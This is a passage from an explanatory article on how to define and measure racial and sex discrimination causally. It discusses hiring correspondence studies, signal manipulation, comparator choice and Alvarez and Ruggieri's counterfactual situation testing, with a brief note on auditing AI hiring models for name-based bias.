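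Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change, such as a person's name, dialect or neighbourhood. For this employer, an analyst could estimate separate effects for the name and schooling, but there would be no single effect of race. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested a related approach, asking what gap would remain if Black people had the same family and neighbourhood circumstances as white people. The answer to the same question about diplomas is the 8-point figure. Holland could accept that calculation because it doesn't change anyone's race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the parts of race get their effects from one another, so changing one may alter the effects of the others.

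Weinberger objects that the bundle view does not explain why an experimenter replaces "Emily" with "Lakisha" rather than with any other name. The name matters because the employer infers race from it, which makes it a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

Another reply is to reject the slogan. Pearl holds that one variable causes another if the second "listens to" the first, whether or not anyone could change the first. Clark and Madelyn Glymour also argue that race and sex are causes. The economist James Heckman accused Holland of confusing the practical problem of measuring an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it.

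This reply restores both arrows and the whole 20 points, but it leaves open which change the effects describe. Race may be hard to treat as a cause because there are too many ways to manipulate it, rather than too few. Weinberger lists several, including altering a fetus's genes, a person's appearance, or how other people see that person. The employer reads paper applications, so a change in an applicant's appearance yesterday would have no effect, while a change before birth could affect both the diploma and the decision.

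### Changing the signal

Weinberger proposes adding a signal, S, between the attribute, C, and the decision, E, so that the path is C → S → E. The experimenter changes S from the value it would have under c- to the value it would have under c+. When the applicant's name is changed from "Lakisha" to "Emily", the applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information it would have received about a white applicant.

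Weinberger compares using names to test for discrimination with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. No one can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could describe an original as a forgery and see how much the offers fell. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but authenticity is not the same as the label. Similarly, someone can believe that race is a social construct and much more than a name, and still use names to test for discrimination.

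Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which ordinary people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. An anthropologist who thought people were reacting to the capes would misunderstand the society. Weinberger agrees, but argues that giving an ordinary person a cape would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals better.

Researchers can sometimes study the effect of perceived race without changing what officials see themselves. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police stops during the day with stops at night, assuming that officers could not see a driver's race before a stop at night. A larger racial disparity in daytime stops would be evidence that officers were acting on the race they saw.

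The method works less well when almost everything about a person is a signal. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a performance in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. But people may interpret a smile differently on a man, so this does not show that viewers had judged Clinton fairly. The male Clinton could have smiled less, but then the director would also have had to adjust every other gesture that people read differently in men and women.

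With paper applications, signal manipulation is a convincing way to test for a direct effect, provided the address or school does not also reveal the applicant's race. It cannot measure the 16-point indirect effect through the diploma. Weinberger also suggests that a white applicant rejected because the employer mistook him for Black would not have suffered racial discrimination. Romei and Ruggieri's definition handles this case better because it includes perceived membership in a group. Most hiring experiments use invented applicants, who have a perceived race but no actual one.

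### Experiments with names

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers invented applications, assign the names at random and count the replies. Random assignment ensures that the name has no common cause with the employer's response, so the risk difference equals the total causal effect of the name.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known example in 2004. They sent almost 5,000 résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took names from birth records and surveyed people about which race each name suggested. They excluded names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which the people surveyed did not perceive that way. Employers called back 9.65% of résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

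For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Since about a quarter of all applications got a reply, those with white names were roughly 10% more likely to get one, compared with 50% in the earlier study. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, partly because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

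AI models are easier to test than employers, who might notice two identical applications under different names. A model can score both, so an auditor can observe the two outcomes that Holland and Rubin's definition compares, apart from any random variation in the model's answers. In the *AgentFairBench* hiring test described earlier, the Sonnet model favoured names typical of Black women over names typical of white men by 14.6 points, the reverse of the racial gaps among human employers. But the groups differ in both race and sex, so the figure does not isolate the effect of either.

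The gap researchers measure also depends on what else is in the applications. Suppose they tested the employer with the 20-point gap, and the employer treated their applications like real ones. They would find a gap of 10 points if every application listed a diploma, and no gap if none did. They would find the 4-point natural direct effect only if 40% of the applications listed a diploma, as among the real Black applicants. None of these experiments would detect the effect of unequal schooling. A study that counts only first replies also misses discrimination at interviews or in pay.

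A name can suggest social class as well as race. Weinberger admits that signal manipulation does not separate the two, because the experimenter has to decide beforehand which differences belong to race.

Heckman raised another problem, which concerns characteristics that employers can see but researchers do not record. Suppose two groups are equally good on average in these characteristics, but one group varies more. If the job is demanding and the testers have mediocre résumés, only those who are exceptional in the unrecorded characteristics will get it, and the more varied group will contain more of them. An employer who applied the same standard to everyone would then hire the two groups at different rates.

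Kohler-Hausmann agrees that these studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they isolate the effect of race. In her view, the studies persuade people because of a widely shared moral belief that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Her account and Weinberger's would usually lead to the same verdict on a gap in callbacks, but they diverge when people disagree about which applicants are comparable.

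### Choosing a different comparator

Kohler-Hausmann points out that a man and a woman who wear the same dress to an interview are not comparable in the relevant sense, because employers expect men and women to dress differently. A similar problem arises when an employer fires a man for being married to a man. Comparing him with a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, suggests sex discrimination, but comparing him with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired, suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Weinberger concedes that which woman is the right comparison depends on what the category of sex includes and why the law protects it.

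Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, respond to Kohler-Hausmann's criticism by changing the comparison group. Ordinary situation testing starts with a complainant, such as a woman whom a bank has refused a loan. It finds a set number of women and the same number of men whose finances most resemble hers, then compares the two groups' refusal rates. The new method uses the same women but selects men who resemble what she would have been as a man, according to a causal model. In one example, the woman earns $35,000 a year and the model estimates that she would have earned $50,796 as a man, so the method selects men who earn about that much.

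Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applicants and on survey data about 21,790 applicants to US law schools. For the law schools, they made up a selective admission rule based on grades and test scores. With 15 people in each comparison group, these were the numbers of complainants whose own group had the higher refusal rate:

| Complainants | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
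|---|---|---|
| Women applying for loans | 55 | 288 |
| Non-white law school applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Women applying to law school | 77 | 78 |
| Non-white women applying to law school | 14 | 130 |

The last row treats non-white women as one protected group. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested race and sex separately with the new method, only 8 of these women appeared to face discrimination on both grounds, mainly because race had a much larger effect than sex. They warn that EU law recognises claims based on each ground separately but not on the combination, so the law could miss most of these cases.

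Neither decision rule used race or sex, so neither attribute had a direct effect on the decisions. The additional cases come from differences in salaries, bank balances, grades or test scores that are effects of sex or race in the causal models. These cases may be indirect discrimination, but a bank might be able to justify considering salaries. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that their method can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it starts from a model in which the protected attribute already disadvantages people.

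The new comparator addresses the complaint that analysts change race or sex and hold everything else equal. But the model still has to calculate what a particular woman would have been as a man, so the deeper objection remains. Path-specific methods have the same limitation because, according to Phenomenal World, they also begin by switching race between white and Black in a causal diagram. A court that accepted such comparisons would still need evidence for the size of an adjustment such as the $15,796 difference between the woman's salary and that of her imagined male counterpart.
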